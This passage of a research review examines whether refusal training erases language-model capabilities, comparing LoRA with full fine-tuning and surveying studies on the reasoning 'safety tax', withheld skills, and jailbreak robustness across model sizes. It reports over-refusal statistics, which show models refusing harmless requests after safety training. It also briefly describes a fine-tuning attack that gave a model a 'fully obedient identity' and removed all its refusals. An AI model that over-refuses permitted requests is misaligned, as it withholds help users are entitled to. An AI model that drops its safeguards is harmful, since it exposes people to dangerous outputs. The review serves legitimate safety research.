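The comparison is clearest for Llama, because full fine-tuning and LoRA both brought attack success close to zero. Full fine-tuning on safety data cut Llama's MMLU score from 54.5% to 9.3% and its MATH-500 score from 45.8% to 32.6%, while LoRA left them at 53.5% and 45.6%. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so refusals probably explain much of the fall to 9.3%.

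MMLU is also an awkward measure here because Mou and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it started with the correct letter. Adding general examples raised Llama's score to 63.4%, almost nine points above its starting score, which probably understated the original model's knowledge. Formatting alone could easily change the score by a point or two.

In the other three models, 6% to 8% of WildJailbreak attacks still worked after LoRA, while full fine-tuning stopped nearly all of them. LoRA may have reduced capabilities less partly because the models learned less from it, which would be consistent with the networks being saturated. But on two other sets of attacks, LoRA lowered the success rate to about 1% or less in every model. And full fine-tuning with general data was less safe than LoRA on WildJailbreak, yet still lowered Qwen 7B's MATH-500 score by almost ten points.

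LoRA also lowered Mistral's MMLU score by about 6% of its starting value and its MT-Bench score by about 5%. The larger Qwen model lost more than the smaller one, 3.8 points compared with 1.0 on MATH-500 and 2.2 compared with 1.0 on MMLU. If limited capacity caused these losses, we would expect the smaller model to lose more. But the differences are small, and Mou and colleagues found that the larger model needed a higher rank, so this is only weak evidence against capacity as the cause.

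Full fine-tuning doesn't always do extra damage. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) compared it with rank-128 LoRA adapters for another safety method, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Attack success and general accuracy differed by no more than about 0.6 points. The adapters did reduce over-refusal. The Gemma model answered 94.4% of harmless requests with LoRA and 86.1% with full fine-tuning.

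### Overshoot

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the advantage of adapters with a simple mathematical model in which the network is a single matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The network already performs an old task perfectly and has to learn a new one. Each task's inputs contain a signal plus weak noise, and the two signals are at right angles to each other.

Let C be the error of a network that always outputs zero. The first theorem describes full fine-tuning on the new task until the error stops falling:

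E_new = 0 and E_old ≥ C

The network learns the new task perfectly but loses the old one completely, because the new task's inputs contain noise in the directions that the old skill uses. The old skill turns this noise into small errors, and training eliminates them by removing the skill.

The second theorem says that an adapter of rank r can't learn a task that needs many more than r directions. If d_new is the stable rank of the matrix that would perform the new task, then

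E_new ≥ C · (1 − r/d_new)

whenever r is smaller than d_new. With a stable rank of 10, for example, a rank-1 adapter leaves at least 90% of the error.

The third theorem covers adapters with enough rank. Suppose the new task needs exactly k directions and r is at least k. If the new signal is also strong enough compared with the noise, the adapter learns the task almost perfectly, and

E_old ≤ C · Δ/d_old, where Δ = r − k

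apart from a term that vanishes as the noise gets weaker. Here d_old is the stable rank of the old skill, and Δ is the overshoot, the number of directions the adapter has left after learning the new task. Training uses these spare directions to delete the strongest parts of the old skill, because that is the only way left to reduce the error.

Suppose refusing takes one direction and the adapter has rank 4, so it overshoots by 3. If the old skill is spread evenly over 100 directions, deleting three of them removes 3% of it. If the skill uses only five directions, the same adapter removes 60%. A complex skill should therefore survive an oversized adapter better than a simple one. This held in simulations, where no adapter rank worked well for an old skill with a stable rank of 1.2, only a precise choice worked at 15.5, and a wide range worked at 118.5.

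This theory is about interference between tasks. It assumes the network has enough room for both, since adding the two tasks' matrices together gives a network that performs both almost perfectly. When full fine-tuning destroys the old skill, a better solution therefore exists in the same matrix. The theory doesn't address displacement, because it doesn't cover networks with no room for the new task.

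The evidence on rank is mixed. Rank 1 did best on AIME, as overshoot predicts. But Mou and colleagues found that rank had only a slight effect, in the opposite direction. Very low ranks reduced general performance somewhat more, while very high ones weakened the safety gain. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that adapters, especially high-rank ones, concentrate their changes in far fewer directions than their rank allows. An oversized adapter may therefore overshoot much less than its nominal rank suggests. The same paper recommends training adapters to use more of their directions to learn more and forget less. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with overshoot as a general account of forgetting.

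### Does the adapter avoid the old skills?

Mou and colleagues also examined why LoRA did less damage. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA shifted the model's activations less on ordinary requests and more on jailbreaks, which is what a developer would want. Smaller weight changes don't explain the reduced damage, because LoRA's update was larger than that of full fine-tuning in most layers.

Researchers suggest that the safety adapter works in directions the model doesn't already use. To test this, they compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. The highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They also trained Llama adapters on 4,000 examples of finance or programming. These adapters overlapped more with the original directions and did more damage to general skills than the safety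 adapter.

This supports the overlap explanation, but it doesn't rule out overlap between the adapter and some of the model's capabilities. Eight directions are a tiny fraction of the thousands in the matrix, and rarer skills may depend on the others. Low similarity is also expected by chance, since random directions in a wide layer are nearly at right angles. The 0.4 for full fine-tuning is more informative because it is far above chance.

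Xue and Mirzasoleiman also removed the overlap from a finished adapter for the 14-billion-parameter model by deleting the part of its update that lay along the 64 strongest directions of each original matrix. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up the rest of the update. The modified adapter did slightly better than the ordinary one on three of the four reasoning tests and slightly worse on the other. If overlap with the strongest directions were the main cause of the remaining losses, removing it should have helped more consistently.

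New directions can do harm too. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, studied models fine-tuned on tasks such as programming and mathematics. In the models tuned with LoRA, they found strong directions in the tuned matrix that resemble none of the original ones, which they call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them. When the researchers weakened these directions after training, the models became much better again at predicting pre-training text and lost very little of the new skill.

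An update can be nearly at right angles to the original directions and still cause forgetting, because forgetting depends on how often ordinary text activates the new direction. Comparing weight matrices doesn't measure this, but the null-space method of Niu and colleagues does because it starts from activations on general text.

Shuttleworth and colleagues expect intruder dimensions to accumulate when developers fine-tune a model repeatedly, and LoRA models tended to forget more in their experiments with a series of tasks. Refusal training may cause less forgetting. Mou and colleagues gave Llama three successive rounds of adapter training on different kinds of jailbreak. Attack success fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, while the MMLU score fell only from 54.5% to 53.7% and the MATH-500 score was the same after the third round as before the first.

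### Adapters can still forget as they learn

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) trained adapters of rank 8 to 256 for Llama 2 7B, a chat model that had already been through safety training. Some were trained on OpenOrca, an instruction-following dataset, and others on 100 recent news articles.

The study measured forgetting by how poorly the tuned model predicted the original model's choices on Wikipedia text, a measure closely related to KL divergence. The results lay close to a straight line:

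L_f = s − c · L_ft

L_f is forgetting, and L_ft is the loss on the new data, which falls as the model learns. For OpenOrca, the slope c was 1.73 and the constant s was 2.05. For the news, they were 1.06 and 3.13. Lowering the loss on OpenOrca by 0.1 therefore raised forgetting by about 0.17. The line explained 94.5% of the variation for OpenOrca and 97.4% for the news, almost regardless of rank. Kalajdzievski concludes that neither stopping early nor changing the number of trained parameters avoids forgetting.

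The study's appendix shows that this conclusion is too broad. Kalajdzievski also tried other ways of training on OpenOrca, including full fine-tuning, much larger adapters and training only the top three layers. The line explained 19% of the variation across these methods, and it underestimated forgetting when only the top layers were trained. So the training method can change how much a model forgets for a given amount of learning. An adapter of rank 2,500, with almost as many trainable parameters as the full model, learned and forgot about as much as full fine-tuning did.

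Refusals may also have a much smaller slope than news or general instructions. Mou and colleagues' results suggest this, but nobody appears to have measured it. Their test scores can't show whether it's true, because a model's answers can change a good deal while its score stays steady. After training on OpenOrca, for example, Kalajdzievski's model scored 52.0% on difficult science questions, down from 54.1%, but it gave the same answer as the original model on only 67.2% of them.

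These adapters also damaged safety. The original Llama model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, the version trained on news refused 24, and the version trained on OpenOrca refused 16.

How well LoRA protects a model from forgetting depends on the new task. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), a model instruction-tuned on programming averaged 0.509 on general tests with a rank-64 adapter and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After instruction tuning on mathematics, the averages were 0.567 with a rank-256 adapter and 0.559 with full fine-tuning, so the adapter made almost no difference. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained on competition mathematics with an ordinary adapter had lost about 5.5 points on its old tests by the time its performance on the new task peaked.

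Sometimes LoRA forgets less because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a series of language tasks. Forgetting averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned model ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods learned the new task equally well, although it forgot more with some learning rates and values of α.

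### The small model that LoRA did not protect

Xue and Mirzasoleiman report one clear failure of LoRA in safety training with refusals. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, LoRA no longer balanced safety and other skills well. They measured those skills on COPA, MultiRC and CB, three tests of reading and everyday inference.

Their explanation is that following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning. In their theory, this means d_old is small, so even a slight overshoot does serious damage. But they didn't measure the stable rank of either skill, and Mou and colleagues' results count against the idea. LoRA worked well on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, which were also instruction-tuned. The two models' MT-Bench scores, which reflect how well a model follows instructions in conversation, fell by only 0.12 and 0.01 points.

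The model that failed was also much smaller than the others, so size could be the reason:

| Type of model | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters or more |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | LoRA gave a poor balance | LoRA mostly worked |
| Reasoning | Not tested | LoRA worked |

Neither study separates size from the type of skill. The studies also differ in their tests, safety data and learning rates, any of which could matter.

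Even if size is the reason, the model probably does not lack storage. At 2 bits per parameter, memorising 4,000 refusals would take only about 0.05% of its capacity. Sun and colleagues also taught a Qwen model a third of the size to refuse, and its instruction-following score did not fall once they projected the updates away from general skills.

Small models seem to learn refusals less well from the same kind of adapter. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used rank-8 adapters to train three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Afterwards, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model responded safely to 72% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 93% for Llama 8B. They trained the smallest model for three passes through the data and the others for four, which may explain part of the gap.

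The small model had not reached its limit, though. Lu and colleagues added an earlier stage of training that taught it to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. The share of its responses that were safe rose to 81%, and it answered more harmless requests on all five tests of over-refusal. Its scores on five knowledge tests fell by zero to three points. Lu and colleagues don't report the untuned models' scores, so their results can't show the full loss of capability from safety training at each size.

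Low-rank adapters can work better than full fine-tuning in small models. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) argue that models with under about 500 million parameters store information so densely that full fine-tuning overwrites what they have already learned. They trained five models on 10,000 mathematics problems. In a model with 360 million parameters, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on similar problems from 11.5% to 9.2%, while a rank-8 adapter raised it to 14.8%. In a model with 2 billion parameters, full fine-tuning did better than a low-rank adapter.

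The adapter's success suggests that the small models are not near capacity, although Nair and Tao interpret the results as a sign that they are. Merging the adapter would give a network with the same 360 million parameters and higher accuracy, so the network had room for the improvement even though full fine-tuning did not achieve it. These experiments tested the skill the models were learning, so they provide little evidence about the loss of unrelated skills.

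To settle the conflict, researchers would have to safety-train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the case missing from the table, with the same data and settings. If LoRA preserved its reasoning, small size alone could not explain the failure. They should also train a larger Qwen2 chat model and test it on COPA, MultiRC and CB. If LoRA failed there too, the simplicity of the skill or something about those tests would explain the failure better than size.

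### What a merged adapter proves

A separate adapter gives a network extra storage. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 8B has 3 million parameters, which could hold 6 million bits at 2 bits each. That is more than three times what memorising 4,000 refusals would take. Someone who thinks safety fine-tuning displaces existing skills because the network is full could therefore argue that the adapter preserved those skills by adding storage.

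Merging the adapter into W answers this objection, because it removes the extra weights and leaves the outputs practically unchanged. Full fine-tuning could have reached the merged weights, since it can change every entry of W by any amount. If the merged model refuses as reliably as the fully tuned one and keeps a skill that the fully tuned one lost, then safety fine-tuning did not have to displace that skill.

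For Llama 8B, at least 13 of the 13.2 points lost on MATH-500 were avoidable, since LoRA lowered the score by only 0.2 points and stopped nearly as many attacks. The inference is less exact for Qwen and Mistral, where more attacks still worked after LoRA, because teaching those models to resist the remaining attacks might have lowered their scores further.

Low-rank adaptation doesn't show that the network had spare storage. The adapter may have strengthened a connection between existing features, which would take almost no room. It may also have overwritten something that no test covered, such as a few rare facts.

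When a model loses capabilities after safety tuning with an adapter, that is even weaker evidence about whether the loss was unavoidable. The adapter's rank may be too low, its learning rate may be wrong, or it may push the model in a direction that the model also uses to process ordinary text. Any of these could explain the losses that remain under LoRA, such as Mistral's 6% loss on MMLU.

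## Whether lost abilities are erased or only withheld

If safety fine-tuning displaces a skill in a saturated network, the network no longer has that skill. A lower test score isn't enough to show this, because a model that still has the skill may refuse the question, answer in the wrong form or mistake one kind of task for another. Researchers can distinguish lost skills from unused ones by counting refusals among the wrong answers, changing the prompt, retraining the model briefly or examining its activations.

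### Scores below chance

After Mou and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on safety data, Llama 8B scored only 9.3% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a guesser's score would rarely differ from 25% by more than a percentage point. Lost knowledge alone therefore can't explain the model's score. The model must have failed to give a usable answer to most of the questions.

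We can estimate how many from

score = share of usable answers × accuracy on those answers

About 37% of the model's answers were usable if it was only guessing whenever it answered, and about 17% if it had kept its original accuracy of 54.5%. Because the same score is consistent with both total ignorance and intact knowledge, we can infer from it that most answers were unusable, but almost nothing about what the model still knew.

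An answer had to start with the correct letter, so refusals and correct answers that opened with an introductory phrase both scored zero. Mou and colleagues also read some of the output and found that the models with collapsed scores frequently refused harmless instructions, though they don't report how often.

Their DPO results support the same conclusion. Full DPO on safety data cut Llama's MMLU score to 11.8%, but its MATH-500 score stayed at 45.8% and its programming score fell only from 68.6% to 67.4%. It would be odd for a network to run out of room for general knowledge and lose nothing in mathematics. The Mistral result is less clear, because DPO cut its MMLU score to 0.16%, or about 22 correct answers, but also cut its programming score by almost half.

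A better test would sort the responses into right, wrong, refused and unreadable, and compare the two models' accuracy on only the questions the tuned model answered. The questions have to match because a model might refuse mainly those about law or medicine. Researchers can also ignore what the model writes and check which of the four answer letters it assigns the highest probability, since a model that is about to refuse may still rank the right letter first.

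In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used low-rank adapters to teach several models to reason in Greek, and asked them to give the answer on a final line in a set format. After supervised fine-tuning, about a quarter of the responses lacked that line. Reinforcement learning cut the share to 2.5%, so the models had not lost the ability to produce it.

They also trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the average scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In one such comparison on logic questions, the share of true statements the model recognised as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3% because it had started answering "unknown" instead. A single training run can therefore produce an apparent loss of several points that is unrelated to what the model was learning.

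### The safety tax on reasoning

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, report some of the largest losses from refusal training. They started with three reasoning models, s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B, whose developers had all built them from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They then ran full fine-tuning for five passes through 1,000 safety examples, using one of two datasets:

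- DirectRefusal puts the same six-word thought before every refusal, like the data that Xue and Mirzasoleiman used for their adapters.
- SafeChain pairs each harmful request with a long chain of thought, different every time, that considers the request before the model answers.

The table gives the results for s1.1-32B. The last column is the share of 1,000 unseen harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

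| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers and lowered the average reasoning score by 31 points. SafeChain cost 7 points and left the model far less safe. For the other two models, Huang and colleagues measured reasoning on GPQA alone:

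| Model | Training | GPQA (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 32B | Before safety training | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| | SafeChain | 54.5 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B | Before safety training | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.8 | 1.2 |
| | SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |

LIMO lost eight points to SafeChain and became no safer, so that loss can't be the price of safety.

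Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results don't support a claim that strong, because they tested only SFT that updated every weight, at a fairly high learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Xue and Mirzasoleiman avoided most of the loss by using adapters instead.

### Shorter thoughts or weaker reasoning?

A reasoning model gets much of its accuracy from writing out long workings. Five passes through 1,000 examples that each contain only a six-word thought could teach it to think briefly about everything, which would lower its scores even if it could still reason well. Scores fell less after training on SafeChain's long thoughts, which fits this explanation. But SafeChain also changed the model's behaviour much less, and this could instead be why scores fell less.

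If DirectRefusal had only switched off the long workings, we might expect the model to fall back to the original chat model's level. DeepSeek did exactly that on GPQA. The s1.1 model fell further, to 48.8% on MATH-500 against the chat model's 65.2%. It may have lost some reasoning ability, or it may have written even less working than the chat model. Huang and colleagues didn't report the length of the workings on these tests, so either is possible.

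Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, trained smaller Qwen3 models on DirectRefusal with rank-32 adapters. They averaged four reasoning tests and also measured how often the models refused harmless questions that sound dangerous:

| Parameters | Reasoning before (%) | Reasoning after (%) | Harmless questions refused before (%) | Refused after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.0 | 40.6 | 5.2 | 83.6 |
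| 1.7 billion | 64.9 | 64.0 | 1.2 | 61.6 |
| 4 billion | 74.5 | 74.3 | 0.8 | 32.0 |

A model can evidently learn to think briefly about harmful requests without doing the same on mathematics problems. The two larger models reasoned roughly as well as before but refused far too often. The smallest model lost four points, which is consistent with a shortage of capacity but also within the range that changing the seed produced in the Greek experiment.

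Leaving out the thoughts altogether can be much worse. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals in their own training data, the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning score dropped from 77.2% to 57.8%. Perhaps examples with no thought teach a model to skip thinking, while examples with a short thought keep it thinking before it answers. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning.

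Researchers could test whether s1.1 keeps its mathematical ability after DirectRefusal by starting its reasoning on each mathematics problem with a few neutral sentences and preventing that reasoning from ending early. If its score returned to about 90%, that would mean the training had shortened the reasoning but left the ability in place.

### Prompts that bring answers back

In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a general explanation for withheld skills. On their account, a language model implicitly infers the task from each prompt, and fine-tuning skews that inference towards the tasks in the new training data. The old skill remains, but the model uses it less often.

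Refusals alone could push a model's test score below chance. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when it tries to answer them, and the odds that it answers rather than refuses are 99 to 1. If safety training multiplies the odds of refusing by 300, the odds of answering become 99 to 300. The model then answers about a quarter of the questions and scores about 20%, which is below chance on a four-choice test, even though its skill is unchanged.

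Kotha and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data and small networks. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, looked for the same effect in models with up to 13 billion parameters. (They are a different team from Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the projection method.) Sun, Yang and colleagues trained each model on a series of tasks and then returned to earlier ones, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In one case, a model made the kind of mistake that Kotha and colleagues' explanation predicts when it answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a task it had learned later, instead of "entailment".

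The researchers first gave each model the beginning of a correct explanation to continue. Llama 2 13B needed the first 40% of the explanation to return consistently to its old accuracy, Llama 2 7B needed 50%, and a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 80%. This is weak evidence that the ability was only withheld, because the researchers found that only the first 20% of the explanation was free of hints about the answer. Given that much, the larger models recovered only partly.

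They then searched for a meaningless string of characters to add to each question. With the right string, the models answered over 90% of the forgotten questions correctly. But the search used the correct answer, or part of an explanation leading to it, as its target, so the string may have steered the model to the answer without using the old skill. Choosing among three answers takes only 1.6 bits, and the string can carry far more. A good control would be to run the same search on a model that had never learned the task.

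A few worked examples are a safer aid, provided they show the form of the answer without revealing any of the facts. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found that a model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then go on to write code, which made its answer hard to extract. Worked examples reduced the problem, and they can't have done so by teaching the model who the president was.

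### Retraining without relearning

Brief retraining can also reveal a hidden skill. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, a 2023 paper, found in controlled experiments that an ability that seemed lost returned after further training on a small amount of the original data. However, the model may have learned the skill again, since relearning would also be quick if the model had kept only part of what it needed.

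Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this objection in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pre-trained a network on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

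To test whether the knowledge remained, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the network on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. The facts are random, so learning one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's, and a network that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. But accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the network at the end of training. At most about 4 points of the 90-point fall could be due to lost knowledge. They call the rest spurious forgetting and attribute it to the loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular kind of question.

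Much of this loss was also avoidable. Freezing the lower layers during the second stage raised the final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, and mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%. The network learned the new people almost perfectly either way.

Zheng and colleagues also give a safety example, in which the model lost its tendency to refuse. Training Llama 2 7B on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals, repeated ten times, brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biographies that the ability was only withheld, because if refusing needs as little information as the little-room explanation implies, ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch.

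The split-half method works because the facts are independent. It wouldn't work for French translation, because practice on half the sentences helps with the rest. For a skill like that, researchers would need to compare the tuned model with a similar one that never had the skill, and see how many examples each needs to learn it. Nobody appears to have done either test on skills that a model lost in refusal training.

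### Suppressed first, erased much later

Examining activations requires no retraining. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines them in small networks trained on an artificial grammar. (These are not the Luo, Yang and colleagues who studied BLOOMZ.) In this grammar, each symbol expands into shorter pieces in several interchangeable ways, rather like synonyms. After pre-training, the researchers fine-tuned the networks on text that used only some of the expansions, in one case three out of six.

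The networks soon stopped producing the excluded expansions. But when one appeared in their input, their activations still represented it as equivalent to the permitted ones, and the networks used it to predict what came next. This ability to interpret the excluded expansions broke down only after fine-tuning for orders of magnitude longer. A network trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one of them behaved similarly.

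The time needed to suppress the behaviour grew in proportion to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time before the representations decayed grew with 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second, so a low rate gives a developer much longer to change a model's behaviour before damaging its representations. The researchers attribute the slow decay to random noise that builds up over many updates. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the decay.

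The networks eventually lost real knowledge even though the fine-tuning contained no new rules to store. So even if researchers showed that safety training had erased a skill, they would still have to show that a lack of room caused the loss.

### What an unchanged average can hide

Withheld skills make the loss look larger than it is, but average scores can also understate it. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare answers question by question, counting changes from right to wrong as forgetting and changes from wrong to right as backward transfer.

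Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 four-choice questions correctly both before and after training:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 48 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 28 |

The model's average score hasn't changed, but it now gets 12 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 12 others right that it used to get wrong. If somebody needs the facts it now gets wrong, the 12 new ones don't make up for them.

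Some of these changes are luck. A model that gets 40 questions wrong by guessing should have guessed about 13 others correctly. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many right answers turn wrong by chance as

(1 − a₁)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after training and k is the number of options. Here that gives 0.4/3 × 0.4, or about 5 questions, leaving 7 that count as forgotten. But the formula assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other answer to be wrong the second time. If the model is ignorant of the same questions both times, three-quarters of its 13 lucky guesses should turn wrong. That accounts for 10 of the 12 changes and leaves only 2. Testing the original model twice would give a better baseline.

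With their correction, Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after various kinds of further training. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly of cultural and general knowledge, but clearly improved mathematics. An average over all subjects would have combined these losses and gains into one figure. Training chat models on small sets of worked solutions caused little forgetting. The resulting models included s1.1-32B and LIMO, which Huang and colleagues then damaged by training them on only 1,000 refusals. The content and method of training evidently matter more than the amount.

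Counting individual questions doesn't show whether the missing answers are erased or withheld, as Harmon and colleagues acknowledge. They found that some models trained to reason about code put their answers inside Python programs or gave a number instead of a letter, so the measured amount of forgetting depended on how the researchers extracted the answers.

### A withheld skill is still a cost

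A user who is refused an answer to a medical question doesn't benefit from the answer still being somewhere in the weights, since few users can retrain a model or search for a string of characters that unlocks it. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for training reasoning models to be safe, defines the safety tax as any drop in reasoning performance after safety training, whatever the cause. This is the right definition for judging a product. It also covers changes in what a model does by default, which *CapTrack* separates from what a model can do.

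The cause matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, because restoring a displaced skill would take a larger network or a smaller set of skills, while better training data may be enough if the model is only withholding it. Lee and colleagues trained the same 0.6-billion-parameter model on refusals and reasoning it had written itself, together with ordinary answers to harmless requests. It refused 6.4% of the harmless questions instead of 83.6%, gave fewer harmful answers than before on all three safety tests, and lost only one point in reasoning.

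## Whether refusals hold up better in larger models

A network without room for both refusals and its existing skills might keep the skills and refuse unreliably. If small models lack room, they should refuse less reliably than large ones after the same safety training, or lose more of their existing skills in becoming equally reliable.

### The same recipe at different sizes

When Meta developed Llama 3 in 2024, it found that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe. It tried different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data, and measured how often each model broke Meta's safety policy and how often it refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about stealing the spotlight from a friend. Reducing one kind of failure without increasing the other was also harder in the smaller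 model. Meta shows these results only in a scatterplot and doesn't state the proportions of safety data.

Meta attributes this to larger models being better at distinguishing harmful requests from borderline ones. The 8-billion-parameter model became comparably safe, so it had room for the refusals. But the comparison covers only the two kinds of failure, so it doesn't show whether the smaller model lost other skills in the process.

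Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, give figures for a similar comparison. They trained Llama chat models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, using rank-16 adapters. Each model's training data were jailbreaks that sometimes worked on it, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. In some versions they added an equal number of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. The table shows how often WildJailbreak attacks succeeded and how often the models refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

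| Training data | 8B: attack success (%) | 8B: harmless refused (%) | 3B: attack success (%) | 3B: harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless requests | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless requests | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

The smaller model learned to refuse at least as firmly as the larger one, but it refused more harmless requests. Some of that difference may only be because the smaller model ended up stricter, since attacks on it succeeded less often after every kind of training. But the larger model does seem to have had a better trade-off. When trained on the hardest jailbreaks and harmless requests, it did better on both measures than the smaller model trained on random ones. The margin is small, and each result comes from a single training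 run.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that model capacity matters, but they didn't measure how much either model had stored or test skills such as mathematics. The training data also made a large difference, since adding harmless requests cut the smaller model's wrong refusals from 90.0% to 66.2%. Lee and colleagues got a much larger improvement in a 0.6-billion-parameter model by changing its data, although they tested it on different questions.

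### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested whether size makes a model robust even without safety training. They fine-tuned Pythia models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks, such as detecting spam. They then added short strings of text designed to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

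Larger models were often, but not always, more robust. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack almost always worked on the smallest model but worked less than 20% of the time on the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 models were also mixed.

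The Pythia models are useful for testing the full-network explanation because they were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The smallest has 14 million parameters in its original form, so it saw about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than in the small network that Marek and colleagues judged to be full. If being full made all behaviour fragile, the smallest Pythia models should have been the least robust on every task. However, these tasks don't involve refusing, so they can't rule out a problem specific to refusals.

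The Qwen2.5-Instruct models had been through safety training, and the attack succeeded if it made a model answer a harmful request. It succeeded less often at each larger size from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each safety example.

They found support for this by training the classification models on attacked examples in rounds of 1,000. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but with enough rounds, attack success fell below 5% at every size. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved. Even very small networks could therefore learn to resist the attack without getting worse at the task, although the researchers didn't test the networks' other abilities. Larger models also resisted the attack better when the attack string appeared in a slightly different place than in training.

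This may be why Llama 3 8B needed more safety data. A model that learns less from each example needs more examples, whether or not it has spare capacity.

### Fifty-nine small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They sent each model 70 harmful requests, first directly and then using 11 kinds of jailbreak. More than a third of the models complied with over half of the direct requests.

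The study used rank correlations to look for what made models vulnerable. These run from −1 to +1 and compare the order of the models on two measures. The correlation between size and average attack success was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. Two elaborate kinds of jailbreak tended to succeed more often on larger models, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50.

Models pre-trained on more text resisted direct requests better, with a correlation of −0.49 between the number of training tokens and attack success. This counts against a simple saturation account, in which more pre-training should leave a small model with less room for refusals. The comparison isn't controlled, since developers who can afford more pre-training may also do more safety training. But if saturation were the main obstacle to refusing, we would expect some sign of it here.

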